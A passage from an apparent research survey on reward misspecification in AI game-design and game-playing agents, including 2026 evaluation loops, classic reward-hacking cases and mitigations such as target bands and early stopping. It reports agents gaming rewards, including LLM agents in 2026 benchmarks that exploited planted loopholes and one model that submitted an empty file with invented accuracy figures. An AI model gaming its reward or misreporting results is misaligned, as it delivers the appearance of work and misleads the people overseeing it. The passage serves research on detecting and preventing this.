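A smaller model that had to play the games itself improved more with training, which raised the share of clear pairs it ordered correctly from 61.4% to 69.8%. Some of this gain may have come from playing better and so seeing more of each game. The model was still less accurate than the judges that watched recordings of people playing.

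Even the untrained judges had a rank correlation of about 0.38, more than twice the checklist's 0.174. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of games, but it suggests that a general impression of 16 frames may predict people's ratings better than dozens of checks on whether things work. Zhou and colleagues didn't use the trained judge to guide revisions, so we don't know how well its scores would still match people's ratings if games were revised to raise those scores.

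### Two loops that people rated more highly

Two other systems from 2026 revised games using feedback from language models and did better with human viewers. Both used GameCraft-Bench, a set of 140 tasks for the game engine Godot. A coding agent submits a game along with up to ten *demonstrations*, which are recorded sequences of button presses. The benchmark replays them, and a language model scores the footage against a hidden checklist that covers the art, the depth of the content, and whether the game works.

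*Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents Play2Evolve, a loop that first repairs a game until it fits the original description. It then proposes new mechanics and artwork, using a video-generation model to make some of the images and animations. After each revision, a judge compares recordings of the old and new versions and keeps the new one only if it is better and nothing important has broken.

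The average benchmark score rose from 50.8 to 60.1. Twelve people also watched clips from 30 of the games and rated their overall quality from 1 to 5. The first versions averaged 2.38, the repaired versions 3.27 and the versions with new content 3.67. An adapted form of Play2Code, given the same development budget, averaged 2.43.

*PlayCompass* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used two checklists. One is fixed and contains the requirements from the original description. The other changes every round, as a language model looks at frames from the current version and suggests visible improvements. For a game about a musical garden, for example, it suggested different illustrations for the result screens because they all looked alike.

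After three rounds, the average score across 55 tasks rose from 52.6 to 66.6. A similar loop that used only the fixed checklist reached 61.2. In a blind comparison of videos from 30 tasks, volunteers preferred PlayCompass's game in 25 and the other loop's in two, with three ties. The volunteers didn't compare either game with the original version.

### Better scores from better recordings

Part of PlayCompass's gain came from changes to the demonstrations rather than the games. When Zhai and colleagues kept the original games but replaced the demonstrations, the average score rose by 4.0 points, more than a quarter of the total gain of 14.0. For many features, the benchmark uses the best score from any demonstration. A boss fight earns nothing if no demonstration reaches it, so a demonstration that does reach it raises the score without any change to the game.

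This can be a fair correction, since the boss fight was already in the game. But the score can also rise for worse reasons. Mao and colleagues examined a boxing game with seven demonstrations. Its art score averaged all seven, so leaving out two plain training scenes raised the total from 59.1 to 60.7.

They found a more extreme case in another benchmark, which runs automatic tests on the game's code. They wrote a fake restaurant game that displays ten coloured blocks and a moving bar, with no food, customers or player. It passed all 20 tests because most of them check what the program reports about itself, and this one reported everything they required. A real version of the game passed 19.

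The size of the improvement also depends on the judge. All of PlayCompass's agents and the benchmark's main judge used versions of GPT-5.6. With that judge, PlayCompass led the loop with the fixed checklist by 5.4 points. With two of Google's Gemini models as judges, the leads were 3.3 and 2.3 points, and the smaller figure was just short of statistical significance. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.6 favoured work from its own family, because the Gemini judges gave higher scores to every version, which leaves less room for differences.

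### Why the results differ

These loops and AAAWorld's automatic feedback all relied on language models, but people's ratings fell in one case and rose in another. No experiment has compared these approaches directly, but the difference has several likely explanations.

AAAWorld's feedback consisted only of repair requests. To test the value of new goals, Mao and colleagues continued from the same repaired games in two ways. Further repairs moved the average benchmark score from 56.59 to 56.63, while adding new mechanics and art raised it to 58.21. They describe this as a test on 15 games but report identical averages for a separate study of ten games, so one of the descriptions may be wrong.

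Zhai and colleagues similarly found that PlayCompass scored 4.7 points lower without its changing checklist. Suggesting all the improvements at the start was no better than suggesting none, so the advantage came from looking at each new version.

Another possible reason is that Play2Evolve throws away revisions that make a game worse, while each revision in AAAWorld built on the one before. However, PlayCompass keeps every revision that runs, and it still did better than versions of the loop with stricter checks. In one of those versions, the art changes that the internal judge rejected would have raised the benchmark score by 3.7 points on average. It rejected real improvements because it couldn't confirm them from the recordings.

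The recordings also limit what a loop can improve. In tests for PlayCompass, the judge lacked enough evidence for 18% of its checks on art and 62% of its checks on content, such as later levels. Zhai and colleagues therefore limited the changing checklist to improvements in the art. PlayCompass led the fixed checklist by 10.8 points for art and 1.7 for content, and the content lead wasn't statistically significant.

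Much of the difference may therefore come from how people judged the games. The volunteers for Play2Evolve and PlayCompass watched videos, where better art is easy to see. AAAWorld's playtesters played the games themselves, and playability affected their overall ratings more than visuals did. On average, they rated good-looking games that played badly slightly below other versions of the same task, and plain games that played well slightly above. So a loop that mainly improves the art could produce games that appeal to viewers but disappoint the people who play them.

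## How agents exploit a wrong reward

Most well-known cases of reward hacking in games involve player agents, partly because their failures are easy to see. Anyone watching can tell that a boat going in circles isn't racing, but someone has to play a designer agent's games to find out that they are bad. The same mistakes in a reward can mislead both kinds of agent, so player agents' exploits are a useful guide to what a designer agent might do.

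### Points that never run out

Most people would say the aim of the boat-racing game *CoastRunners* is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress round the course. OpenAI trained an agent to maximise this score, assuming that a high score would mean a good race.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing agent that found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, without finishing the race.

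The agent can keep earning points by circling the lagoon after a race would have ended. If a full race earned 1,000 points and each lap of the lagoon earned 50, the agent would outscore the racers after 21 laps.

Dharna and colleagues point out that the agent might never have learned to circle on a course without a lagoon. The same reward can therefore be safe on one course and useless on another. This is a particular problem for a designer agent, because it changes the course. If it were rewarded for its test player's score, it could build the lagoon itself. This is an inference, but something similar has come up in level generation.

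In *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space*, Volz, Schrum and colleagues (2018) searched for *Super Mario Bros* levels in which a test player jumped as often as possible, or as rarely as possible, using the number of jumps as a rough measure of difficulty. But a player stuck under an overhang can keep jumping on the spot, so a level with one trap may score as if it were full of obstacles. Volz and colleagues averaged ten simulations per level, partly because of such outliers.

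The search for levels with few jumps needed a separate penalty for unbeatable levels. Lower scores were better. A completed level scored its number of jumps minus 1, and an incomplete one scored 60 minus the fraction of the level that the player had covered. A level completed with 10 jumps therefore scored 9, while one where the player got stuck halfway scored 59.5. Without the 60, the second level would have scored −0.5 and ranked as better. Volz and colleagues chose this penalty after preliminary experiments to discourage levels that trap the player and leave it jumping, which suggests that the search had been finding such levels.

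### Damage that heals

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in *StarCraft II* in which a separate agent controls each soldier. To help the agents learn, its designers rewarded them for reducing an enemy's health or shields. But the shields of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, recover over time.

Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to spare Protoss units they could have destroyed, let the units' shields recover, and then attack again. Suppose an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shields. Destroying it at once earns a reward of 150, but letting the shields recover fully ten times first earns 650.

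The reward counted damage but not recovery. Similarly, a designer agent that earns points for mending a maze and loses none for breaking it has an incentive to break the maze so it can mend it again. The same reasoning suggests that a coding agent rewarded for the number of bugs it fixes would earn more by writing a faulty game first. Rewarding the change in the total number of bugs would remove that incentive, just as rewarding the change in route length does for the designer agent.

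### Intermediate points that replace the goal

*NetHack* (1987) is a game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return to the surface. Success is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would have almost nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore often use the game's score, which also rewards killing monsters, collecting gold and going deeper.

In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents learned to stay on the early levels and kill monsters there. Dharna and colleagues describe the score as an imperfect substitute for progress towards the amulet. Unlike the boat's circling, this looks like sensible play for a while, because beginners also have to kill monsters to survive.

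*Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents* (2020) describes a similar failure in PINSKY, a system that evolves levels and player agents together. In a version of the *Zelda* dungeon, one agent took the key, killed a monster, and then kept swinging its sword forever. The researchers also tried a simpler reward, which was positive only if the agent reached the goal, higher if it got there sooner, and negative if it died. With this reward, the share of levels agents solved in dungeons with several doors rose from 12.7% to 29%.

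Designer agents also receive intermediate points, such as credit for code that compiles or a game that responds to key presses. An agent could presumably collect these points by making one trivial game after another, never attempting a more ambitious one that might not run. *AAAWorld* provides some evidence of this risk, since revisions guided by its checklist raised the checklist score while players' ratings fell.

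### Balance without a contest

Because a designer agent controls the test, it can also satisfy a reward by removing the difficulty that the reward was supposed to measure. When the designer agent built by Gisslén and colleagues was rewarded for the failure of a player that had stopped learning, it converged on impossible jumps. In a version of PAIRED, the designer agent's reward rose when one of the players succeeded, and the agent seemed to make the task easier for that player.

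Rewards for balance may carry a similar risk. In *Balancing of competitive two-player Game Levels with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), two programs play each level several times. A win for the first player counts as 0, a win for the second counts as 1, and a draw counts as a win for both. An average of 0.5 means perfect balance. The designer agent earns a reward for moving the average towards 0.5, with a bonus for reaching it exactly.

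If the programs play ten matches on a fair level where draws are impossible, they will win exactly five each only about 25% of the time. On a level where every match is a draw, the average is always 0.5, so the designer agent always gets the bonus for even results. An agent might therefore learn to make levels where neither player can get ahead, for example by placing unlimited supplies beside both starting positions. This is an inference from the formula.

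### Novelty from flowers and water

An agent playing *Pokémon Red* may take thousands of steps before it wins a badge. To encourage exploration, a researcher named Whidden rewarded the agent for seeing new screens. The system stored small copies of past screens and gave a reward whenever the current screen didn't closely match any of them.

At first this worked, and the agent soon left its starting room. But then it stayed in one part of the first town, where the combined animations of flowers, water and people walking about kept producing new screens. Ten objects that each switch independently between two positions can produce 1,024 different screens without the player taking a step.

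Whidden solved the problem by requiring a screen to differ more before it counted as new. Dharna and colleagues note that an agent told only that flowers were present, not given their exact pixels, wouldn't have had this problem either, though it might have found another source of endless novelty.

A level-designing agent rewarded for unfamiliar tile patterns could presumably keep changing the scenery while every level played the same way. Rewarding it for a player's learning progress would in theory be safer, because random scenery, such as flowers, has no more pattern to learn than white noise.

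False novelty appeared in ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles. One language model writes a puzzle and its solution, and a second labels the skills the puzzle requires, such as recursion. The goal is to fill an archive with puzzles covering every combination of ten skills. When the researchers started the archive with only three puzzles, the first model began adding comments that described its puzzles as needing advanced skills, though the code was simple. The second model based its labels on these comments, so the archive seemed to fill with varied puzzles. The researchers fixed this by showing the second model only the code.

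If a system rewards a game-designing agent for new kinds of games, and a language model decides what kind each game is from its written description, the agent could earn as much reward by changing the description as by changing the game.

### A judge with one camera angle

People can recognise many of these tricks, but an agent trained on human judgements can also learn to fool the people judging it. Researchers used human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and they also tried to teach a robot hand to grasp a ball. The evaluators watched short clips from a single camera, and the robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be grasping it.

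The evaluators understood the task but couldn't judge depth well enough to tell success from failure, so the researchers added visual depth cues. More evaluators watching from the same angle would probably have made the same mistake.

When a judge scores a game from a recording, the score depends partly on what the recording shows. PlayCompass, for instance, gained points from new recordings of unchanged games. This suggests that an agent trained with a judge that watches only the first minute would learn to put all its best material there, since the later levels could be empty without affecting its reward.

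### The best of 100 games

These stories might suggest that optimising an imperfect measure always ends badly, but it doesn't. Suppose a system generates 100 games at random and keeps the one with the highest score. Each game has a true quality $Q$ and a measurement error $E$, and its score is

$$S=Q+E.$$

Let $Q$ and $E$ be independent and follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, so the winning score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5.

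Quality and error vary equally, so on average each contributes half of a game's score. The winner's true quality is therefore about 1.8, or about half its score. That is still better than 96% of the games the system generates, but with a perfect measure the system would have found one with a quality of about 2.5.

Choosing from 10,000 games raises the winner's score to about 5.4 and its quality to about 2.7. The overestimate grows, but quality keeps rising because, under these assumptions, a higher score always predicts higher quality.

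The first is a *heavy-tailed* error, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. If the errors follow the Cauchy distribution, a standard example, the top score among 100 games is typically about 46, but the true quality of the game with that score averages less than 0.1. Choosing the top scorer from a few games still helps, since its score is often moderate. As the number of games increases, the winner is more likely to have an enormous error, and its expected quality falls back towards 0.

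In a game generator, such an error could come from a rare bug that makes the score meaningless. Limiting scores to between 0 and 1 doesn't fully solve the problem, because a game that wrongly scores 1 due to a bug would still rank above every correctly measured game with a lower score.

Heavy tails can cancel the benefit of selecting the highest-scoring game, but they don't make that game worse than a random one. That happens only if changes that raise the measure also lower quality. For example, a maze might have 100 floor tiles, split between the main route and its side branches. Its quality is the number of route tiles multiplied by the number of branch tiles, while the proxy reward is the length of the route.

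| Tiles on the route | Tiles in branches | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 1,600 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 90 | 10 | 900 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

Up to 50 tiles, a longer route makes a better maze. After that, every extra tile makes the maze worse, but the reward keeps rising. Random mazes rarely have routes as long as those near the bottom of the table, so a system that picks the best of 100 random mazes may never find one, but a designer agent that trains for millions of steps can build one by moving one tile at a time.

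### Why a safe proxy is almost impossible to guarantee

A 2022 theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows that, if policies can vary freely, almost any proxy reward will rank some pair of policies in the wrong order. A policy's average return is the sum of the rewards for each situation, weighted by how often the policy reaches it. If the true and proxy sums differ by more than their scale or a constant, some small change to the policy will raise one and lower the other. For example, suppose true quality is the number of junctions plus the length of the route, and the proxy counts only the length of the route. A generator that averages 10 junctions and a route of 20 steps has a true value of 30. One that averages 5 junctions and 22 steps raises the proxy from 20 to 22 but lowers the true value to 27.

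Limiting the agent to good policies doesn't help, because even a small neighbourhood around one policy usually contains such a change. It can help to give the agent a finite list of policies instead. For example, if the only choices are three generators with 2, 4 and 6 junctions and routes of 10, 20 and 30 steps, the proxy ranks them correctly. But reinforcement learning adjusts a policy gradually rather than choosing from a short list.

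How often training actually finds such a change is a question for experiments.

### Stronger agents and sudden failures

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on flawed proxy rewards in four simulated settings: traffic control, a pandemic, blood sugar management, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They varied the agents' abilities by changing the size of the neural network, the length of training, the precision of the actions and the quality of the observations. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than weaker ones.

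In one traffic task, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The aim was to keep journeys short, but the proxy reward was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks let the car merge, while those with larger networks stopped it on the slip road so that the other cars didn't have to slow down.

Suppose an agent is rewarded for the average speed of ten cars. If merging slows all ten to 25 metres per second, that is the average. If one car waits instead of merging and the other nine drive at 30, the average is 27. The agent therefore gets a higher reward by keeping one car waiting, even though its driver never gets home.

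As the networks grew, the agents' behaviour switched suddenly from one strategy to the other, and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*. Testing a reward with a weak agent can therefore miss an exploit that only a stronger agent would find.

In a later example, from *NetHack*, an agent has to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. Earlier methods had often failed at this task. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent, trained with extra rewards based on a language model's assessment of progress, that appeared to succeed 40% of the time. It was actually staying on the first level and hunting for a yellow mould to eat. The mould made the character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance. Eventually a monster next to the agent would look like the Oracle, and the reward function would record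 a success.

Earlier algorithms hadn't found this trick. The researchers suspect their agent found it because it explored the game more thoroughly.

Giving a designer agent a stronger model without changing its reward carries the same risk.

### A peak in true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured over-optimisation more directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every output would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model to represent people's true preferences. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgments, then optimised a language model's answers to score highly with the proxies.

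*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* tested what happens when a language model's answers are optimized against a proxy reward model, which was trained on labels from a second, "gold" reward model. It compared reinforcement learning with *best-of-n* sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

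To put both methods on one scale, they measured how far optimisation had moved the language model from its original behaviour. Their distance, $d$, is the square root of the KL divergence between the new answers and the old ones. The gold scores followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$.

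The divergence for best-of-$n$ is $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, so the curve can also show how many samples are too many. The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Samples | Distance, d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100,000 | 3.24 | 1.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The decline after the peak is slow because each tenfold increase in samples adds only a little distance. Reinforcement learning can move a model much further, so it can cause a larger decline with the same proxy.

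Larger proxy models, and proxies trained on more comparisons, allowed higher gold scores. A better reward model delays over-optimisation, but these experiments don't suggest that it removes the peak. The experiments used written answers rather than games, and a gold model as a substitute for people. The quality of a designer agent's games would probably follow a similar curve, but its constants could be very different.

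Dharna and colleagues recount an accident at OpenAI in which a team optimised a language model too strongly for positive sentiment, and it began steering every story towards a wedding party. The transitions were usually reasonable, but in at least one case the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

Paul Christiano, whose team trained the model, suggested that the reward model was a weak predictor of sentiment and more confident about weddings than about other happy events. Something similar could happen to a designer agent trained on players' ratings. If the reward model is most confident about one popular type of game, such as a simple puzzle with bright colours, the agent may answer every request with that type of game. Each game could still be pleasant to play, so ratings of individual games might not reveal the problem.

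### What language-model agents did in 2026 tests

The experiments by Pan and by Gao predate language-model agents that can write and run programs. Such agents know a lot about games and can often work out what a task is for. Several benchmarks published in 2026 tested whether these agents still exploit rewards.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts a set of small grid games from 2017 into text. In one of them, Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a circuit, and it earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. As in *CoastRunners*, the agent can collect points without racing, by repeatedly stepping on and off the same arrow. A second score, which the agent never receives, measures its progress round the track.

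GPT-5-mini fell into this loop without any training on the game. In one run, it wrote in its reasoning that it had been moving back and forth, but it kept doing so. A version of Qwen3 that reasons at length completed laps instead, although its instructions didn't mention them, and got a hidden score of 48. Another version's hidden score rose from −9 to 22 when it was told to complete laps.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models on the visible points. Before training, these models did badly on both scores. Afterwards, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters earned about 22 visible points, but their hidden scores ended near 0, whereas good racing scores about 50. They had learned to step back and forth on one arrow. Because they found this strategy so early, they never tried a full lap, and training had no better behaviour to reinforce. Similarly, a designer agent could find a simple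 game that earns a decent reward straight away and never try a more interesting one.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted loopholes in text games. In *Wordle*, for example, the agent could guess the word or look for a hidden file that contained it. Other games came with source code that had an exploitable bug. Because the researchers had planted each loophole, a program could record exactly when an agent used it.

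One study tested five models on *Wordle*, the Tower of Hanoi and a sliding puzzle at five levels of difficulty. For most models and games, hacking became more common as the game got harder. Explicitly forbidding hacking made it less common but didn't eliminate it. In a separate test with ten games of *Wordle* in a row, models that had hacked once almost always did so again. They remembered the earlier games and knew where to find the file, which makes the repetition less surprising.

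Across the full benchmark, 12 models hacked in an average of 17% of runs, but a model's rate could differ greatly between types of loophole. GPT-5.4 never opened the hidden solutions, yet it exploited the planted bugs in 28% of runs. The figures depend on a strict definition of hacking, which includes merely reading a hidden solution.

The third benchmark is closer to the work of an agent that writes games. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models long computing tasks, such as cleaning data, training a predictor and reporting its accuracy. The models could read files and run code, and the shortcuts were the kind found in ordinary test systems. One model read the program that would check its report and found that it never opened the trained predictor. The model then submitted an empty file with plausible but invented accuracy figures.

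Each task also had a harder version that had the same shortcuts but required more work to solve honestly. Successful honest solutions took a median of 23 steps, compared with 12 for the standard version. Every model hacked more often on the harder versions, and the average rate doubled from 4.6% to 9.2%.

| Model | Standard tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
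| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the models that started at zero are too small to be reliable individually, but the pattern across all 13 models is clear. These models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, so the rates may be out of date.

Ability alone doesn't explain why some models hack more than others. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, 88.5% and 87.9%, but only o3 hacked on the standard versions. Training seems to matter. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but R1-Zero, whose later training relied on reinforcement learning, hacked in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for V3. Their training differed in other ways too, so Thaman doesn't attribute the whole gap to reinforcement learning.

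Hacking also rose sharply in tasks with at least five linked steps. The benchmark tested the fifth step on hidden data, so it was the first step the models couldn't check themselves. Models that showed their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their hacks, often by saying that the shortcut was more efficient. Checking only for stated justifications would have missed the other 28%.

A coding agent that designs games would meet both conditions that Thaman links to more hacking. Making a game enjoyable is much harder than making it pass a list of checks, and the agent can't confirm by itself that people will enjoy the result. If its reward depends on tests that it can read or influence, its incentive to exploit them will be strongest on the most ambitious games.

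## Revising the reward and limiting its optimisation

When a designer agent exploits its reward, its developers can rewrite the reward, or keep it and limit how strongly the agent optimises it. Rewriting fixes only the faults that someone has noticed. Limits also give some protection against unnoticed faults, but they restrict the agent even where the reward is right.

### Rewriting the reward after seeing the levels

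People who use PCGRL usually write a reward, look at the levels it leads to, and adjust it. *PCGRLLM* gives most of this work to a language model. The starting point is a short story, such as one in which the player must get past a bat to reach a key and then leave through a door. The loop has five steps:

1. The language model writes the reward as a short program that compares a 16 by 16 dungeon before and after an edit.
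2. An agent that edits at random tries the reward for one episode. The language model receives the average reward, its spread and the share of zeros, and adjusts the weights. This step runs five times.
3. A designer agent trains on the reward for 50 million steps.
4. The language model inspects the finished levels, picks one problem and explains how the reward may have caused it.
5. The language model rewrites the reward, and the loop returns to step 2.

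Each story goes through six versions of the reward, so it needs six full training runs. The second step catches rewards whose scale would make training difficult. In one example, the random agent's average reward was −647.

The experiments used four stories. Two require certain monsters near the player's route. A route-finding program measures the share of those monsters that are within two tiles of the route. The other two require a locked door between the player and a treasure, with a key within reach, and the program checks whether the player can get through. The table shows average scores over five runs with GPT-4o, where 1 is perfect.

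| Story | Model's reward, one attempt | Model's reward, full loop | Human-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat | 0.007 | 0.071 | 1.000 |
| Bat and scorpion | 0.004 | 0.249 | 0.369 |
| Key, door and treasure | 0.013 | 0.873 | 0.007 |
| The same, with a bat holding the key | 0.107 | 0.467 | 0.033 |

After normalisation, the full loop averages 0.420 overall and the human-written rewards average 0.422. The averages are close even though people were better at combining requirements about monsters and the model was better at separating areas with a door. A person who kept revising could probably beat 0.007 on the door story, so the comparison doesn't show the best that people can do.

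The benefit of inspecting levels is also less certain than the averages suggest. With specific feedback, the sixth version of the reward scored 0.427, compared with 0.287 without feedback. But the first versions, written before any feedback, scored 0.009 and 0.380 respectively. Feedback cannot explain that gap of 0.37, so the later gap of 0.14 could also be due to chance.

The same group's earlier system stopped after the second step, so it never showed its language model what a trained agent built. On the four stories, this shorter method averaged between 0.009 and 0.162, depending on how the model organised its attempts.

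*ChatPCG* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) originally tested that system on a different task, in which a designer agent adjusts the health, speed, damage and other properties of four heroes who fight a boss together. People wrote one reward, which moves the heroes' win rate towards 70%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote another, which is meant to give the heroes distinct roles.

| Reward | Average error in win rate | Difference between heroes |
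|---|---|---|
| Random changes, no training | 0.44 | 0.356 |
| Win rate | 0.22 | 0.288 |
| Language model | 0.39 | 0.404 |
| Both combined | 0.21 | 0.231 |

The language model's reward made the heroes more different, but only slightly more than random changes did, and it nearly doubled the error in win rate. Combining the two rewards removed the gain in variety. The measure of variety only compares the heroes' numbers, so it is weak evidence about their roles. Baek and colleagues ran each version three times. They used scripted players, so nobody knows whether people would enjoy the resulting fights.

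### When a language model scores its own levels

In the main experiments with stories, a human-written route-finding program scored the levels. Two of the three search strategies used its scores to decide which version of the reward to revise next. *PCGRLLM* also tested these strategies with the language model's own scores instead.

With the program's scores, feedback raised average performance from 0.001 to 0.163 under one strategy and from 0.053 to 0.142 under the other. With the language model's scores, feedback lowered it from 0.261 to 0.050 and from 0.125 to 0.069. The different starting points again suggest a lot of chance variation, but for each source of scores, the direction of change was the same under both strategies. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may inspect levels much better.

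The human-written check has its own weakness, because its published formula counts the required monsters that the player meets but ignores any others. A dungeon full of bats, scorpions and spiders would therefore get full marks for a story about one bat. However, a worked example in the same paper lowers a level's score to 0.67 for one type of monster that the story didn't ask for, so the program may be stricter than the formula. If it isn't, repeated revision could produce crowded dungeons that score perfectly.

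Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, had language models write both the rewards and the measures used to rank them, with no human-written check. They note that Eureka, a well-known system in which a language model writes rewards, still relied on people to define success. Their system matched or beat Eureka on control tasks, but the average candidate reward failed, so it needed several runs to find a good one.

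Success is much easier to describe in a control task than in a game. If a language model writes both the reward and the measure of success, both may rest on the same mistaken assumption, such as that more monsters make a dungeon more exciting. A dungeon with more monsters would then score higher on the measure even if players found it no more exciting.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that a designer writes a reward with particular cases in mind. The reward is good evidence of what the designer wants in those cases but may be meaningless in others.

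In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The designer tests the reward on maps without lava and forgets to mention lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may later drive through it. But on the original maps, a reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour, so the written reward is no evidence that lava is safe.

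To make this precise, let $\tilde r$ be the written reward and $r^*$ the true one. Let $V(\tilde r,r^*)$ be the true reward that a robot earns, on average, if it follows $\tilde r$ in the cases the designer considered. The chance that the designer writes $\tilde r$ is assumed to be

$$P(\tilde r\mid r^*)\propto e^{\beta V(\tilde r,\,r^*)},$$

where β describes how good the designer is at writing rewards. If β is 0, the written reward is no evidence at all. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward, and the robot chooses the plan whose worst result among a sample of likely rewards is best.

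The same reasoning could apply to a maze editor. Suppose a designer rewards route length after looking only at mazes with plenty of junctions. The written reward fits two possible aims equally well, since the designer may want length alone or length only if the maze has junctions. A folded corridor of 100 steps scores 100 under the first aim and 0 under the second, while a branching maze with a route of 40 steps scores 40 under both. A cautious agent builds the branching maze because its worst score is higher.

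In small grid worlds, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this method kept the robot out of lava more often than following the reward literally did. It helped even when the robot had no lava detector and received only raw measurements of the ground. The method worked less well when the robot first had to classify every tile as dirt, grass or target, because the robot could then mistake lava for one of these.

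The method requires working out how an agent would behave under many possible rewards, which for a designer agent could mean training a separate policy for each one. Its caution is also a drawback, because the robot avoids every unfamiliar thing, whether it is lava or what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". A designer agent with the same caution might reject a promising new game mechanic. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot could ask the designer about such cases, but they didn't test this, and their experiments didn't involve game design.

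*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to several environments. The designer writes a separate reward for each, and the method combines them as evidence about one underlying aim. This might have helped with the novelty band for *Super Mario Bros*, which was based on outdoor levels and penalised Nintendo's underground ones, because a designer could have written a separate band for each type.

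### Targets instead of maxima

A flawed reward does less harm if the agent has no reason to push it to an extreme. PCGRL's thresholds, the 70% win rate for the boss fight and the novelty band for Mario levels all work this way.

In the earlier maze with 100 floor tiles, where quality is route tiles multiplied by branch tiles, an agent that maximised the route ended with a quality of 0. If the agent instead gets full reward for any route between 40 and 60 tiles, every maze that earns full reward has a quality of at least 40 × 60 = 2,400, close to the maximum of 2,500.

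However, someone has to know where to put the band. Within a band from 80 to 100 tiles, quality could be anywhere from 1,600 down to 0. A range can be based on existing games, but one that fits one type of level may exclude another, as happened with the underground levels. A band also gives the agent no reason to prefer the best design inside it.

Setting a target range for one feature does not protect the others. A boss fight decided by a ten-sided die can meet a 70% win rate exactly, regardless of the player's skill. One of the rewards printed in *PCGRLLM* sets a target range of one to three monsters of each type, but it also adds 10 points at every step on which no type has more than three, so an empty dungeon receives those points too.

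Search can use a similar limit. *Quantilizers*, which *Correlated Proxies* lists among the alternatives to penalties, choose at random from the top-scoring fraction of options instead of taking the highest. Suppose a bug gives one game in 10,000 a near-perfect score. A search that keeps the best of 10,000 games has about a 63% chance of selecting a game with the bug. Picking at random from the top 10% reduces that chance to about 1 in 1,000.

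Limiting optimisation lowers quality when the score is sound. In the earlier example, where quality and measurement error both followed bell curves, the highest-scoring of 10,000 games had an average quality of about 2.7, compared with about 1.2 for a random choice from the top 10%.

### Stopping before true quality falls

Another way to avoid extremes is to end training early. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested many pairs of true and proxy rewards in small simulated worlds. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder.

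They explain this geometrically, treating a policy as a point in a many-dimensional space whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. Each reward is a direction in that space. At first, training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy. Because no frequency can fall below zero, the policy eventually reaches a boundary and has to move along it. The new direction may still increase the proxy while reducing the true reward.

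This leads to a rule for stopping. Suppose the directions of the true and proxy rewards differ by at most an angle θ, and training is moving at an angle φ to the proxy. In the worst case, training is moving at an angle φ + θ to the true reward. The true reward can't fall as long as that sum is at most 90 degrees, which is the same as

$$\cos\varphi\ge\sin\theta.$$

The left side is the rate at which the proxy is rising, as a share of the fastest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so training should stop when the proxy rises at less than half that rate.

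The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it is pessimistic because it stops as soon as any plausible true reward might fall. It gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of world. If the assumed angle is too small, the protection can disappear.

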